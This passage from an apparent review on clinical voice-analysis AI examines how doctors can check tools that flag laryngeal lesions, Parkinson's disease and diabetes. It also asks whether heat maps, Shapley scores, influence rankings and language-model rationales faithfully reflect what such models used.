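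Paul and colleagues provided no voice samples, so their result does not show what a doctor could add by listening. In the Beijing study, the 32 clinicians had the recordings, the acoustic measures and the patient information. Before seeing the card, they chose the right category in 49.8% of assessments and recognised 53.9% of the precancerous or malignant lesions. The difference between 5% and 49.8% can't be attributed entirely to the voice, because these clinicians were choosing from a list of seven categories and the patients were different. Hou and colleagues say that nobody has properly measured how much the voice adds.

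The VHI-10, a ten-item questionnaire on how a voice problem affects daily life, can help identify some conditions. *Is a voice‐specific instrument more indicative of stroboscopy results* (2020) found its score a good indicator of vocal fold paralysis and of a narrowed larynx, better than several of the usual questions about the voice. Neither the score nor the usual questions identified partial paralysis, reflux or scarring well. Fink (2013), in *The Role of Laryngoscopy and Videostroboscopy in Diagnosing Dysphonia*, warned that unless the cause is obvious, relying on history and a basic examination may be dangerous even for the first three months.

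### How far trained listeners agree

The Beijing card includes GRBAS ratings, so a doctor might check it by rating the voice herself. This works only if trained listeners give the same voice similar ratings.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when listeners agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Suppose two listeners each call half of a set of voices rough. They would agree on 50% of the voices by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are usually called "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial".

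In 2024 *The influence of listener experience, measurement scale and speech task* compared GRBAS ratings from students and speech-language pathologists. Averaged across the groups, agreement (kappa) was 0.44 for sentences, 0.35 for a sustained "ah" and 0.30 for another sustained vowel. More experience did not consistently mean better agreement. Pathologists who specialised in voice agreed better than students with no experience on running speech (0.44 against 0.27), but slightly worse on sentences (0.41 against 0.45) and worse on both vowels.

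Choosing listeners carefully does not guarantee close agreement. *Psychoacoustically guided midfrequency band-limiting improves the diagnostic utility of classical acoustic measures* (March 2026) used three trained raters selected for reliability, with a kappa above 0.40, and averaged their scores to get a reference rating.

The main alternative to GRBAS is the CAPE-V, on which a listener marks features such as roughness and strain along a 100 mm line. Agreement on it varies widely. *Chronic voice disorder after coronavirus disease 2019 infection and its treatment*, a case report, cites a 2014 test of the Persian version in which agreement between listeners ranged from 0.32 to 0.85 on the intraclass correlation, another scale on which 1 is perfect. When the same listeners rated again, agreement with their own earlier ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.86, so it was not close on some features.

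If the card gives the teacher's roughness as 1.3 and the doctor would have said 2, she learns very little from the difference. On average, the Beijing model's GRBAS scores differed from the clinic's own ratings by 0.25 points. That is close, but the model learned from ratings made at the same clinic, and a doctor trained elsewhere may use the scale differently.

### Can specialists hear Parkinson's disease?

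Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection*, gave specialists and a model the same listening task. Four speech-language pathologists and three neurologists, all experienced with Parkinson's disease, judged 64 clips of up to 30 seconds. The clips came from a Quebec research network that records patients and healthy controls with headset microphones in a quiet room. In each clip, the speaker held a vowel, repeated sentences, read aloud, recalled a memory or described a picture. The researchers balanced the clips by diagnosis, sex, language (French or English) and task.

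For each clip, the specialist decided whether the speaker had Parkinson's disease, rated their confidence and chose a main reason. Specialists cited voice quality in 95% of judgements of sustained vowels. When the speaker was reading aloud, they cited voice quality in 58% of judgements and prosody (rhythm and intonation) in 40%. They rarely cited the choice of words, though it accounted for 17% of their reasons when the speaker was describing a picture.

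The model used Whisper, a network built for speech recognition, with a small classifier on top. Plantinga and colleagues trained the classifier on recordings of other people from the same Quebec collection. The model performed about as well as the specialists overall, and better on mild cases, the youngest speakers (aged 53 to 62), women, and the two tasks in which people spoke freely. Where specialists gave prosody as their reason, the model's F1 score was 0.87 and theirs was 0.83, a gap within the margins of error. The specialists did worse with people speaking a second language, because they could not tell whether odd rhythm or a search for words came from the disease or from the language. The model did not show the same drop.

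Splitting the 64 clips by age or severity leaves small subgroups. The model had also trained on recordings from the same collection, which the specialists had not heard before, so part of its lead may come from having learned how these particular people spoke and made their recordings. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that models can detect subtle irregularities that people overlook. This is plausible, and the ability would matter most in mild disease. But they did not identify which cues the model used, and they describe it as a black box.

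The test was also artificial, as they point out, because a neurologist would normally watch the patient walk, feel for stiffness in the arms and ask how long the problem had lasted. That examination is a much better check on a suggestion of Parkinson's disease than listening again, although Plantinga and colleagues cite an estimate that general neurologists get the diagnosis right only 76% to 86% of the time.

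### When the doctor and the tool disagree

If a model is supposed to detect Parkinson's disease from changes in the voice that no one can hear, a neurologist who replays the clip and hears a normal voice has not refuted it. She would hear a normal voice whether the model had detected the disease or had responded to a hum in the room. Listening is less useful as a check the more a tool relies on differences people can't hear.

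In the Beijing study, clinicians chose a category before they saw the card, and their choice differed from the model's in 429 of 800 assessments. The model was right in 240 of those (56%), the clinician was right in 102 (24%), and neither was right in 87 (20%). A clinician who assumed the tool was wrong whenever they disagreed would have been mistaken more often than not, but one who always accepted the model's category would still have been wrong in 44% of the disagreements.

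Agreement between clinician and model was more informative. They chose the same category in 371 assessments, and that category was right in 296 of them (80%). Both had the same recordings and patient information, so a misleading feature could lead them to the same mistake. These percentages apply to one model and one group of clinicians, and would change with a weaker model or better listeners.

A doctor can often detect a bad input by listening to the recording. She may hear a cough in the middle of the vowel, a second person talking, or the patient stopping halfway through the sentence. She may also know that the patient had a heavy cold that day. Brann, Polle and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Type 2 Diabetes from 20-second Speech Recordings*, asked participants about respiratory health, smoking, sleep and the recording device for similar reasons. The doctor can also check that the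 software has the patient's correct age and occupation. Any of these faults is a good reason to repeat the recording, but the recommendation can still be wrong when there are none.

### Four ways to check a recommendation

If listening again cannot settle whether the tool's recommendation is right, the doctor needs another kind of check. The right check depends on the condition, and so does whether the tool still saves anything once the doctor has done it, which matters to any department thinking of buying one.

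| Recommendation | What can check it | What the check costs | What the tool may still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laryngeal lesion | Direct inspection soon afterwards, with a biopsy if needed | A specialist appointment and brief discomfort; more for a biopsy | Waiting time for urgent patients, but not the examination itself |
| Type 2 diabetes | A blood test | A finger-prick or blood sample and a laboratory fee | Blood tests for people with low scores, at the price of some missed cases |
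| Worsening heart failure | Only what happens to the patient later | Days or weeks of waiting, in which the patient may come to harm | A hospital admission, if early treatment prevents it |
| Depression | An interview or a questionnaire | A few minutes for a questionnaire, much longer for an interview | Little if every patient answers the questions anyway; more if it finds people nobody would have asked |

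No one can reliably detect type 2 diabetes by listening to a person's voice. Brann and colleagues cite evidence of strained or hoarse voices in people with diabetes, but the more noticeable changes occur with nerve damage and poor blood sugar control, and a person with early disease may sound healthy. Their model uses an embedding of 1,024 numbers. A doctor can check its result with an HbA1c test, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months.

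Klick Labs (2023), the research arm of a Canadian company, announced a diabetes detection model in October 2023 with 89% accuracy for women and 86% for men. The model was developed with 267 people and used six to ten seconds of voice plus age, sex, height and weight. Хусаинов describes the group's new study, published on 3 September 2026, in the Russian-language article *Учёные научились выявлять признаки диабета 2-го типа по голосу с помощью смартфона*. In that study, 461 adults recorded 14,759 short English sentences on their own phones, and the models, one for each sex, did not need age, weight or laboratory values. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 71.3% for women and 72.4% for men, compared with 50% for guessing.

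The lower figures probably better reflect what the voice contributes, since age and weight predict diabetes without a voice recording. But the two studies measured accuracy differently and had different participants, so the lack of health data may not explain the whole drop.

Brann and colleagues, who work for the British company thymia, compared their model's results with home HbA1c blood tests, sending kits to 801 people from an online group of 7,319. The model flagged 82% of those whose result was in the diabetic range and 47% of those whose result was not. The 82% is very uncertain because only 35 people had a result in that range. Of those 35, 29 already knew they had diabetes, so the study included only six of the undiagnosed people a screening tool is supposed to find.

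To see what such a tool might save, take 1,000 adults, 20 of whom have diabetes without knowing it. (Brann and colleagues estimate that 7% of UK adults have type 2 diabetes and that about 30% of cases are undiagnosed, which comes to roughly 2%.) One could give everyone a blood test, or only those whom the voice tool flags. A third option is QDiabetes, a risk score that UK guidance recommends, calculated from facts such as age, weight and family history. With the error rates from the blood-test group, the results would be:

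| | Blood tests needed | Cases found | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everyone | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Voice tool first | 477 | 16 | 4 |
| QDiabetes first | 328 | 14 | 6 |

The tool would avoid about half of the blood tests and miss a fifth of the cases. These figures may understate its performance, because Brann and colleagues invited many people with high voice scores to take the blood test, which tends to raise the share of false alarms. Among all 7,319 people, based on self-reported diagnoses, the model flagged 76% of those with type 2 diabetes and 31% of those without it. At those rates, the number of blood tests would fall to about 320, and five cases would be missed.

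In the blood-test group, no difference between the model and QDiabetes was statistically significant. In the full group, QDiabetes was better, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.80. A practice that already has its patients' weight and family history on file would therefore gain little from phone recordings of them reading a fable. The model also did worse in people with high blood pressure (AUC 0.65), and a doctor would want to test many of them for diabetes anyway.

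Brann and colleagues reasonably answer that only 40.4% of eligible adults in England attend the health check meant to catch such conditions. Someone who never comes in might still speak into a phone for 20 seconds. Europa Press' *Una IA puede detectar el riesgo de diabetes tipo 2* (2026) reports that they see voice screening as a complement to blood tests, and that family doctors might use it to decide whom to test. The study did not look at whether people who skip a health check would turn up for the blood test.

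Using a low score as a reason not to test would be riskier. None of the 83 people in the lowest-scoring group had a blood result in the diabetic or prediabetic range. For diabetes, this is weak evidence, because there were only six new cases among the 736 people who had not reported the disease. A random 83 of them would have included fewer than one case on average.

An alert for worsening heart failure is meant to warn the doctor before signs appear. The doctor can weigh the patient, look for swollen ankles, listen to the lungs and order a blood test for strain on the heart. Abnormal findings can support the alert, but normal findings do not refute it, since the signs may not have appeared yet.

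Later events may not show whether the alert was correct either. Suppose the doctor responds to the alert by raising the dose of a diuretic, and the patient stays well. The treatment may have prevented an admission, or the alert may have been false and the patient would have stayed well anyway. One patient's outcome can't distinguish between these possibilities, so a study has to compare similar patients with and without the alerts.

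**Depression.** A clinician can check for depression quickly by asking about symptoms, but the result depends on what the patient is willing to say. If the tool flags a man who then denies every symptom, he may be well, or he may be hiding how he feels. Another questionnaire would have the same limitation. A longer interview, or a relative's account if the patient agrees to it, gives the clinician more evidence but doesn't make the diagnosis certain.

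### Checking the teacher's recommendation

The hoarse teacher's case is easier to check because a clinician can look at his larynx. His card suggests a benign lesion, but two of the seven votes were for a precancerous or malignant lesion, which triggered the alert.

The doctor should form her own view before she opens the card. If she listens afterwards, she may hear what she expects, and her agreement will count for little as a second opinion. She plays the sentence as well as the vowels because listeners agree better on sentences. She notes that the voice is rough and slightly breathy. Then she asks the patient about smoking and alcohol, trouble swallowing or breathing, ear pain, a lump in the neck, and any recent operation. A worrying answer would be a reason to examine him urgently, whatever the card shows.

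Next the clinician checks the inputs. The recording is clean, and the software has the patient's age and occupation right. She measures jitter again with the same program and gets 2.9%, as before, so the number is correct and his voice is irregular. A polyp or an early cancer could cause that, and she can't tell which from the recording.

The clinician does not have to decide from the recording, because after six weeks of hoarseness the patient is due a laryngoscopy anyway. The alert can bring the examination forward but should change little else.

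If one of those two votes had gone to "benign" instead, the alert would not have gone off, and the card would have shown five of seven votes for a benign lesion. Sending him home to rest his voice and come back in two months would still be risky, because the alert misses about one dangerous lesion in seven, and the category on the card is even less reliable. Across the Beijing study's two test groups, 308 people had a card showing a category other than precancerous or malignant, and 23 of them, about one in 13, had a precancerous or malignant lesion. Those 308 included healthy controls, so the share among hoarse patients was higher.

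Examining a harmless nodule is also a much smaller mistake than delaying the diagnosis of a cancer. The teacher was due an appointment anyway, and the examination would show the doctor what to treat. Delay could give a cancer two more months to grow, so the teacher needs the laryngoscopy whatever the card and the alert show.

A family doctor also should not delay a referral because the software raised no alert, even though negative results are nearly always right where cancer is rare. *Auditory voice-perception analysis sensitivity and specificity in the screening of laryngeal disorders* describes a five-day public voice campaign in which doctors examined 567 people and suspected cancer in four. Software that reported no cancer in anyone would have agreed with the doctors about cancer 99.3% of the time while missing all four suspected cases.

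The accuracy of laryngoscopy depends heavily on the examiner's experience. In *Real-time detection of laryngopharyngeal cancer using an artificial intelligence-assisted system* (2023), ten laryngologists judged 200 endoscopy videos, 120 of which showed cancer of the larynx or throat. Experts correctly judged whether cancer was present 96.5% of the time, and trainees 77.8%. Identifying the exact type of lesion is harder. In *The influence of clinical experience on reliable evaluation*, observers assessed 30 videos recorded with a high-definition camera and narrow-band imaging, which uses coloured light to make blood vessels stand out. Agreement among experts, measured by kappa, was 0.77 on whether a lesion was malignant and 0.57 on its type. Experts agreed more than listeners usually do about how rough a voice sounds, but they can still be wrong.

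Stroboscopy can provide further evidence, because a lesion that has grown into the deeper layers of the vocal fold tends to stiffen it. In *Vocal folds irregular mucosal changes*, a small study from May 2026, part of the fold failed to vibrate in 16 of 22 patients with high-risk lesions and in 1 of 18 with low-risk ones. The card was probably right if the doctor sees a smooth polyp on a fold that moves freely, but if she sees a white, uneven patch on a stiff fold, she will want a biopsy regardless of how many votes went to "benign".

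Vasanthi.L, Ramalingam and Narayanan (2024), in *The Diagnostic Efficacy of Flexible Fiberoptic Laryngoscopy and Its Correlation With Histopathology*, stress that a lesion can look benign and still be malignant, and that only removing it and examining the tissue confirms the diagnosis. Doctors usually treat benign-looking lesions first with voice rest and therapy, so many patients never have tissue taken. If the teacher's smooth polyp does not shrink, or its appearance changes, the doctor should look again and consider a biopsy.

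## How to tell whether an explanation reflects what the model used

Suppose the written rationale on the teacher's card attributes the benign category to mild roughness, raised shimmer and years of heavy voice use. The clinician can confirm that his voice is a little rough, his shimmer is high and he has taught for twenty years. Even so, the model may have chosen "benign" because of his age or a hum in the recording.

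An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to a clinician, and faithful if it names what the model's output depended on. The teacher's rationale is plausible, but nobody has shown whether it is faithful. A faithful explanation can also sound absurd. Models trained on the Pitt corpus apparently detected Alzheimer's disease from background noise, so a faithful heat map of one of their outputs would have highlighted the gaps between the words. A neurologist might have found that map ridiculous, but it would have given her a good reason to distrust the tool.

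Clinicians can judge for themselves whether an explanation is plausible, but they can't tell from the explanation alone whether it is faithful, because they would already have to know what the model used. Testing faithfulness requires experimenting on the model, and the right experiment depends on the kind of explanation.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours a spectrogram to show where the model's output was most sensitive. Most versions start from gradients. For each point of the spectrogram, the software calculates how much the model's score would change if the energy there changed slightly, and it gives the points with the largest effect the brightest colours. The integrated gradients method repeats this calculation while the input changes step by step from a blank to the real recording, then adds up the results. Grad-CAM, the gradient method that Ebraheem and colleagues met most often in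 clinical voice research, does the calculation on a layer inside the network, so it marks broad patches instead of points. Guided backpropagation discards negative contributions along the way, which produces a cleaner picture. (A cleaner picture is easier to look at, but that doesn't make it more faithful.)

A heat map shows a clinician when something in the recording mattered to the model and at roughly which frequencies. It is important to know if the bright patch falls on a cough or on the interviewer's voice. But the map doesn't show why the patch mattered. A bright band at 4,000 hertz during the teacher's "ah" could come from air leaking between his vocal folds or from microphone hiss. The bands are not specific to one disease either. In the studies that Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed, heat maps emphasised high frequencies in Parkinson's disease, mild traumatic brain injury and voice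 disorders.

The most direct test of heat maps on disordered speech is Mancini, Paissan and colleagues' *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explainability Methods in Parkinson's Detection from Speech* (2024). They used recordings of 100 Spanish speakers, half of them with Parkinson's disease, and applied six heat-map methods to a HuBERT-based model that was right about 81% of the time. For one recording that the model classified correctly, three of the methods highlighted different parts of the spectrogram. The maps generally concentrated on high frequencies, perhaps because of particular speech sounds. Mancini and colleagues concluded that the maps were faithful to the model but that experts could not easily understand them.

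The second half of that conclusion is easier to accept than the first. With the best method, integrated gradients, the model's confidence rose for 79% of recordings when it received only the highlighted parts, which suggests the maps highlighted something the model used. But removing those parts barely lowered the model's score, by 0.013 with integrated gradients and by 0.001 with the weakest method. Mancini and colleagues attribute this to the model's raw outputs already being small.

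They also trained a second model to detect Parkinson's disease from the heat maps alone, and it reached 89% accuracy, compared with 82% from the original spectrograms. They describe dividing the maps to balance the diagnoses but do not mention keeping each speaker's maps together, so leakage may have inflated the 89%. That would weaken the result as evidence that the maps contain what matters for detection.

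Mancini and colleagues proposed making heat maps easier to understand by letting the clinician hear the highlighted sound, and by colouring whole speech sounds, such as the "s" in "sun", instead of scattered points. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) had already tried colouring whole speech sounds to explain how a model tells real voices from synthetic ones. These maps scored better on faithfulness than ordinary heat maps, and they scored better than randomly chosen speech sounds with all but one of the underlying methods. A speech-language pathologist could make more use of "the model relied on his s sounds" than of a bright area on a heat map, although the sounds that reveal a synthetic voice may be quite different from those that reveal disease.

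### Shapley scores

When a model works from named features such as jitter or pause length, the software can score each feature's share of the result. The usual method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Each feature's score is the average change in the output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

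Take an invented tool that scores the risk of Parkinson's disease from two features, jitter and pauses. For one patient it gives 0.20 with neither feature, 0.35 with jitter alone, 0.30 with pauses alone and 0.60 with both. ("Without" a feature means that the software fills in values from other people in place of the patient's own.)

| Order of joining | Jitter adds | Pauses add |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter, then pauses | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
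| Pauses, then jitter | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.225 | 0.175 |

Jitter receives 0.225 and pauses receive 0.175. They add up to 0.40, exactly the difference between 0.20 and 0.60, which is one reason people like the method.

These scores show a clinician which features raised the result and by how much on average. She can also check the values of any features she can measure. Suppose she measures the jitter again and finds that it is unremarkable and the software got it wrong. With the corrected value, the tool would give about 0.30, the score with pauses alone, rather than the 0.375 she might expect from subtracting jitter's 0.225 from 0.60. In this model, jitter and pauses together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley method splits that extra amount evenly between them without showing that it exists, so she has to run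 the tool again to find out how a corrected value changes the score.

Real tools have far more features. With 50, there are about a quadrillion combinations, so software estimates the scores from a sample of them. When features rise and fall together, as jitter and shimmer often do, how credit is divided between them may depend on details of the model that have no clinical meaning. A Shapley score also describes the model, not the patient. Jitter can score high even if it has nothing to do with Parkinson's disease, if the model learned a coincidence in its training data.

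### Concepts, past recordings and sound clips

Some models first estimate speech features that clinicians already have names for. Ebraheem and colleagues describe how Mathad and colleagues measured hypernasality, the excess air through the nose that children with a cleft palate often have. Their network estimates, moment by moment, the probability that the child is producing a nasal consonant, an oral consonant, a nasalised vowel or an oral vowel. A formula then compares the nasality the network detected with the nasality the phrase should contain. Because the final score is calculated from those estimates, they necessarily reflect what the model used. A speech-language pathologist can listen for whether the child said "m" where the phrase has a "b", but she can't see how the network made each estimate.

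The GRBAS ratings on the Beijing card work differently from this kind of explanation, although they look similar. Hou and colleagues trained the model to produce each rating as a separate task, and the category comes from a vote among readings, with no formula connecting it to the ratings. If the doctor thinks a breathiness rating of 0.4 should have been 2, she has found an error in the rating, but she still doesn't know whether the category would change.

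A tool can also justify its output with recordings of past patients. In *Towards Dys-XAI*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for a model that grades dysarthria as absent, mild, moderate or severe. They used TORGO, one of the datasets in which a model could do as well using the silent parts of the recordings as using the speech. For each new recording, the software ranks the training recordings by how strongly they supported or opposed the result, and the clinician can play them.

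The ranking rests on how a model learns. Every training recording pushes the model's internal settings in some direction, and mathematicians call that direction a gradient. The software saves a copy of the model after each pass through the training data. At every copy it multiplies the gradient from the old recording by the gradient the new one would produce, then adds up the results:

influence = sum over saved copies of (gradient of new recording · gradient of old recording)

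The product is positive when both recordings push the model the same way, so the old recording supports the result. It is negative when they push in opposite directions.

Wu and colleagues contrast this with Shapley scores for the same severe case, where the clinician would see a ranking of 88 features with names like "mfcc4_sma3_amean". Recordings are easier to judge because a pathologist can hear whether the supporting examples resemble her patient. But a high influence score means that two recordings affected the model in similar ways, and they may not sound alike. The calculation also uses the correct severity of the new recording, which a clinic wouldn't know yet, so in practice it would have to use the model's prediction instead.

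The method did uncover a fault. Many of the severe test cases had nearly the same top five influential recordings, and when Wu and colleagues played them, several contained no words, even though silences had been removed before training. The near-silent files seem to have come from speakers with severe dysarthria, so the model may have learned to associate near-silence with severe disease. A clinician who expected slurred speech but heard no words would know that something was wrong.

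Other software explains a result by replaying part of the patient's recording. A method called LIME divides an input into pieces, hides different combinations of them, runs the model on each version and fits a simple formula that estimates how much each piece contributed. CoughLIME, which Ebraheem and colleagues mention as an example for future work, does this with coughs from people tested for COVID-19 and turns the result into sound. Listening suits clinicians better than reading spectrograms, and it makes intrusive noise obvious. But the clip only identifies which part of the recording mattered. A doctor who hears half a second of "ah" can't tell whether the model responded to its pitch, its roughness or the room echo, and if the model responded to something inaudible, the clip will sound normal.

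### Taking the highlighted part away

The simplest test of faithfulness, called a deletion test, is to remove the parts of the recording that the explanation highlights and run the model again. If the model depended on those parts, its score should fall. In an insertion test, researchers start with an empty or masked recording and restore the highlighted parts first to see how quickly the original output returns.

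A fall in the score after silencing the highlighted part of a recording means little unless it is compared with the fall from silencing a random part of the same length. Suppose a hypothetical dementia tool scores a recording at 0.80, and silencing the highlighted tenth lowers the score to 0.50. If silencing a random tenth lowers it to 0.52, the explanation is barely better than a random choice, and the model is just sensitive to missing sound. If silencing a random tenth lowers it only to 0.78, the highlighted part probably did matter.

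*Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) shows that an accurate model can come with a poor explanation. The researchers studied a language model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. It was right for 83% of 48 test speakers, averaged over five training runs. They used integrated gradients, a method that scores how much each word pushed the model towards or away from "dementia". The top words were mostly picture vocabulary, fillers and transcription marks. When the researchers masked the highest-scoring words, the effect was weak or went the wrong way, so removing supposed evidence of dementia could make the model more likely to report it.

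Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde could recover the diagnosis fairly well from the model's internal numbers, with an F1 score of 0.80, against 0.47 when they shuffled the diagnoses as a control. The model held information about the diagnosis, so it was not simply guessing, but the highlighted words did not show how it reached its answer. Speech is repetitive, so if a speaker shows the same difficulty in ten places, masking three of them may change little even when the model used all ten. This could explain a weak effect, but it is a less natural explanation for one in the wrong direction.

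Deletion has a further problem with sound, because software usually removes a stretch of speech by silencing it, which creates a new pause. A dementia model may treat long pauses as a sign of disease, so the test itself could raise the score. Heavy deletion also leaves audio that no longer resembles speech. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), a study of explanations for speech translation, confined its main analysis to the first 20% of deletions because the model's outputs meant little beyond that point. *Listening with Attention* (2026) uses both deletion and insertion on speech recognition and treats the results as proxy evidence, not proof that the highlighted sound caused the output.

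For explanations that cite past recordings, the equivalent test is to delete the influential recordings from the training data and retrain the model. When Wu and colleagues removed the most influential 20%, accuracy fell from 36.8% to 0.3% on moderate dysarthria and from 72.3% to 43.1% on severe dysarthria. Removing a random 20% changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. Removing the least supportive 20% improved accuracy, for instance from 5.5% to 17.6% on mild cases.

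These effects are large, but random deletion is too easy a comparison. The recordings with the most influence on moderate cases were largely other moderate cases, so deleting the top 20% may have removed most of the moderate examples from training, which would make any model worse at recognising moderate dysarthria. A harder comparison would delete the same number of moderate recordings at random. Without it, the experiment shows that the ranking finds recordings of the right severity, but not whether it finds the particular recordings that mattered. The baseline model also recognises only 5.5% of mild cases, a problem that explanations alone can't fix.

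A high score on a voice tool's screen is no reason to trust the explanation beside it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested whether confident decisions come with more faithful explanations, using models outside medicine that sort short requests, such as a question about the time difference between California and New York. On average, deleting the words that the explanations highlighted lowered the score faster than deleting random ones, so the explanations did contain information. But the link between a decision's probability and the faithfulness of its explanation was weak to moderate, and its direction changed from one model to another. With one Portuguese model, more confident decisions had less faithful explanations (a correlation of 0.25 with a measure on which higher is worse), while with the same model before its final training, they had more faithful ones (−0.38).

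### Comparing with experts and with other data

Another test compares the explanation with marks that people have made on the recording. Shen and Zhang, whose study Ebraheem and colleagues reviewed, trained a model to detect stuttering and found that its heat maps highlighted the moments that annotators had marked as disfluent. This is reassuring, since highlights elsewhere would have suggested that the model used something other than the stutter. It is weaker evidence than a successful deletion test, because a heat map could highlight the stutter even if the model did not rely on it, for example because loud or abrupt sounds produce large gradients.

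Comparing a heat map with a clinician's marks also requires something that can be located in the recording. A stutter has a beginning and an end, but depression can't be pinned to a particular half-second of speech. Experts may disagree even about more tangible problems. Sheikh and colleagues note that agreement between clinicians on the diagnosis of speech disorders can be low, particularly when the impairment is mild or when two disorders sound alike. If two pathologists mark different places, a heat map that matches one of them is only weak evidence that it shows what the model used.

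If a model emphasises the same features in recordings from another hospital, the pattern is less likely to come from one hospital's microphones. This check requires a different dataset. Ebraheem and colleagues point out that two Parkinson's studies with similar explanations had both used PC-GITA, the collection of 100 Spanish speakers that Mancini and colleagues also used, and that two dementia studies had both used ADReSS, which derives from the Pitt corpus. The studies in each pair may agree because they shared recordings. Even a pattern that appears in two separate collections could come from a fault they have in common, such as recording all the patients in a clinic and all the controls at home.

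Few researchers have run any of these checks on voice tools. Ebraheem and colleagues found 30 studies, published up to February 2025, that tried to explain deep learning models for clinical voice or speech. Six validated their explanations by testing the model itself on external data, and one of those tests covered more than one language. One study compared its explanations with annotations by non-clinicians. Ten relied on a narrative comparison with earlier literature, and another twelve reported explanations with neither a quantitative test nor such a comparison. No study had clinicians formally evaluate the explanations.

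Narrative comparisons are the most likely to mislead a reader. For example, a researcher sees a heat map with bright high frequencies, recalls that Parkinson's disease muffles speech, and writes that the model has learned a known sign of the disease. If the low frequencies had been bright, the researcher could have cited a paper to explain that too. Ebraheem and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

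Much of this literature would not help a doctor with one patient. Nine of the 30 studies used ablation, which removes a feature or part of the model and measures the change in performance across all patients. Nine used t-SNE, which plots embeddings as dots so that similar recordings lie close together. In a plot by Kim and colleagues, benign laryngeal disease overlapped with cancer and with vocal cord paralysis, which helps explain why their model confused these conditions. But such a plot doesn't explain why the tool put the teacher in one category and not another.

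### What clinicians thought of the explanations

Since that review, at least two groups have asked doctors to rate written explanations. Both worked on cognitive impairment.

Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues (2026), in *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight*, started with a model that classifies people as healthy, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease from their words, voice and age. Shapley scores show which words in the transcript pushed the result in each direction. A general-purpose language model then receives the scores, the transcript and the prediction. In four steps, it interprets the scores, interprets standard measures such as vocabulary diversity, combines the two interpretations and writes a short report. For one healthy speaker, the report cites words such as "curtains" and "apron" as evidence of a rich vocabulary.

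Two primary care physicians independently reviewed the reports for 70 people, without seeing the model's prediction or the diagnosis. They agreed in 98% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85, and found that the reports fitted the individual speakers well. Five other clinicians gave the software 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire.

All 70 people were cases that the model had classified correctly, so the study can't show whether a doctor would notice anything odd in the report when the model is wrong. The language model had the prediction at every step and could have written an equally fluent report for a mistaken one. The reports also cover only words, although the model used voice and age as well, so a report would discuss vocabulary even if age had decided the case. "Curtains" and "apron" look like things in a picture that the speaker was describing, and the same kind of task vocabulary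 dominated the unfaithful explanations in Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde's study. Haghbin and colleagues didn't report a deletion test, which would settle whether those words affected the prediction.

In the larger study, *Explainable and Generalisable LLM-based Cognitive Decline Detection with Spontaneous Speech* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, September 2026), five neurologists rated the explanations for 327 Chinese recordings, this time including misclassified ones. The neurologists could play each recording and read the transcript. On a scale from 1 to 5, the explanations averaged 4.36 for clinical relevance and 4.71 for what the researchers call "evidence faithfulness".

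That name could mislead readers, because the neurologists judged whether the recording supported the statements in the text. If the text mentioned repeated words and the speaker had repeated words, it scored well. This check is useful because a language model can invent things that nobody said. But it doesn't test whether the repeated words affected the classification, so a score of 4.71 is evidence that the explanations described the speech accurately, but not that they were faithful to the model.

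The design of Cui and colleagues' model gives some reason to doubt that its explanations reflect what it used to choose a category. The model has two separate outputs. A small final layer turns the network's internal numbers into a category, and the language part writes the explanation. Training adjusts both together, but nothing requires them to use the same evidence. The model learned to write from 1,393 example explanations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial language model. Gemini received each recording with its correct label and was told to explain why the person belonged in that category, so it would have given reasons for any label.

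In two cases, the model's explanation supported a wrong classification. One participant, whose cognitive test scores were in the dementia range, described a picture of a boy on a stool stealing cookies while his mother washes the dishes. The participant said that the mother was cooking and that a grandmother was handing something to the son. The model classified this person as healthy, and its explanation listed identifying the main people and actions as a strength of the description. The other participant, a healthy retired person, talked about reading, walks in the park and playing the stock market, and finished with "that's it". The model classified this person as having mild cognitive impairment. Its explanation counted "that's it" as a possible word-finding difficulty and "old couple" as suspiciously informal.

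A neurologist looking at the picture would probably catch the first error, and she would catch the second by common sense. So explanations like these can help even if they are unfaithful, because a clinician can check their claims about the speech. The ratings support this, since neurologists rated explanations as more clinically relevant when the classification was right, even though they didn't know the correct answer. Cui and colleagues suggest that a weak explanation could mark a case for closer review. This is reasonable, but they did not report how many errors a neurologist would catch that way, or how many correct results she would wrongly reject. Only one neurologist rated each recording, so it is also unclear how closely two would have agreed.

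Wu and colleagues argue that comparing a patient with reference cases is close to how clinicians already justify a judgement. This is plausible and would be easy to test, but they reported no ratings by clinicians for their example recordings.

### Where the Beijing rationale comes from

The text on the teacher's card was produced in a similar way to the explanations of cognitive decline. Hou and colleagues wrote the example rationales from the patient information, the acoustic measures, the clinic's own GRBAS ratings, a set of rules about how each disorder tends to sound, and the final diagnosis. Automatic checks confirmed that each rationale was consistent with the diagnosis, and voice clinicians reviewed the templates and a selection of examples. No one looked inside the model to see what it had used, and they couldn't have, because they prepared the rationales before training it.

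Training on rationales made the model more accurate. In an earlier version, the F1 score was 0.59 without rationales, 0.65 with rationales in a fixed template and 0.68 with rationales in freer prose. The training examples place the rationale before the category, so describing the voice first may help the model choose a category. In that case, the text would be part of how it reaches the answer. Alternatively, the extra text may only have taught the model more about voices. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, and either way they don't show that a particular sentence on the teacher's card is faithful.

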